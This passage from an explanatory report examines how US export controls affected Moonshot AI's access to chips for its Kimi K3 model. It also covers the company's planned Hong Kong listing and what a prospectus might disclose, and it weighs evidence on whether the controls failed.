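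If Moonshot loses overseas chips, it could try to replace some of them with Chinese ones. Feng reported that K3 can run on Huawei's Ascend chips and, according to Alibaba, on Alibaba's Zhenwu M890. Using these for inference would leave more Nvidia chips for training. There is no public evidence that Moonshot could train a model of K4's size on Chinese chips.

### The planned Hong Kong listing

Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, which could produce the first formal disclosure about its chips. The company is not known to have published a prospectus, the document that describes a business to potential investors. It may already have filed a draft confidentially, which Hong Kong allows specialised technology companies to do.

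A Moonshot prospectus would have to explain the main risks to the business, which would include losing access to Nvidia chips, being added to the Entity List and facing claims over the use of Claude. The company would also have to report its main costs. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending on computing in their filings when they listed in January 2026. Similar figures for Moonshot would help outsiders estimate how many chips it used in the first half of 2026.

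A prospectus would be less likely to show which chips Moonshot used. A company can report how much it paid cloud providers without naming the hardware or the country, and Moonshot's lawyers would have good reasons to keep the description general while BIS was investigating. But directors can be liable for false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so any statement in it about the chips would be better evidence than a remark to a journalist.

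The February 17 deadline for overseas data centres falls in the period when Moonshot hopes to sell shares, and investors will want to know how much computing power it will have left. The listing could also attract few Americans, because the Treasury's investment rules exempt shares that already trade on an exchange, but not necessarily shares bought in the initial offering.

### Whether the controls failed

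Critics of export controls can cite Kimi K3 as evidence that the controls failed, because a Chinese company still built a model within a few points of the best American ones. Supporters can respond that the controls are working, because Moonshot has to struggle for chips that its American competitors can simply order.

One argument that the export controls have failed is that K3 performs at a level analysts had not expected from a Chinese model until 2027. Estimates of chip smuggling also suggest that many chips get past the physical controls. If The Information's sources are right, Moonshot used some of those smuggled chips to train K3.

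But much of K3's computing may have come from chips that Moonshot could use legally. Alibaba's cluster reportedly consisted of Hoppers, and before November it was generally legal to rent Blackwells abroad. To the extent that Moonshot used those sources, K3 shows that the controls had gaps, but not what happens when the gaps are closed. The government closed the largest one four months after K3 came out.

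Moonshot's chip shortage is the most obvious evidence that export controls limited its access, but the shortage alone proves little. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July because it could not serve more users, and by November it was looking for capacity on two continents. American AI companies also wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so a fast-growing company with a popular new model would probably have run short even without export controls.

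Prices are better evidence because a worldwide shortage raises them for everyone, while export controls raise them only for restricted buyers. The difference between Chinese and American prices is therefore a rough measure of what the controls cost. At the rent in the Qingyang documents, which Moonshot disputes, $150 million would pay for about 590 B300s. At the American rate that Bloomberg used for comparison, it would pay for about 2,700 over the same period. The 2,700 chips could repeat K3's main run in 90 days, while the 590 would need more than 13 months.

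Moonshot did not have to pay such prices for all its chips. Renting abroad was presumably much cheaper, so the November rule may hurt it more than the ban on sales did. Within three weeks of the rule, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). But some of those deals may only be waiting for a licence, and the total does not measure Chinese customers' losses.

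The two sides also measure different things. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the AI hardware installer Introl, argued early in 2026 that export controls had widened the gap in computing power between the US and China. K3 narrowed the gap between their best models. Both can be true, because Moonshot used better methods to get more out of each chip and may also have saved some work by training on Claude's answers. A laboratory with less computing power can stay close to the leaders this way for a time, but American companies can use the same methods on more chips, especially since Moonshot publishes many of its methods.

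The evidence is consistent with the controls slowing Moonshot down and raising its costs without stopping it. Nobody knows how much they slow it down, because nobody knows what the company would have built with unlimited access to Blackwells. K4 will be a better test than K3 was. If Moonshot releases a much larger model in early 2027, it either had enough chips before November or found another way to get them. K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart, so a much longer wait for K4 would suggest that the rule slowed Moonshot down, though large models are often late for other reasons.
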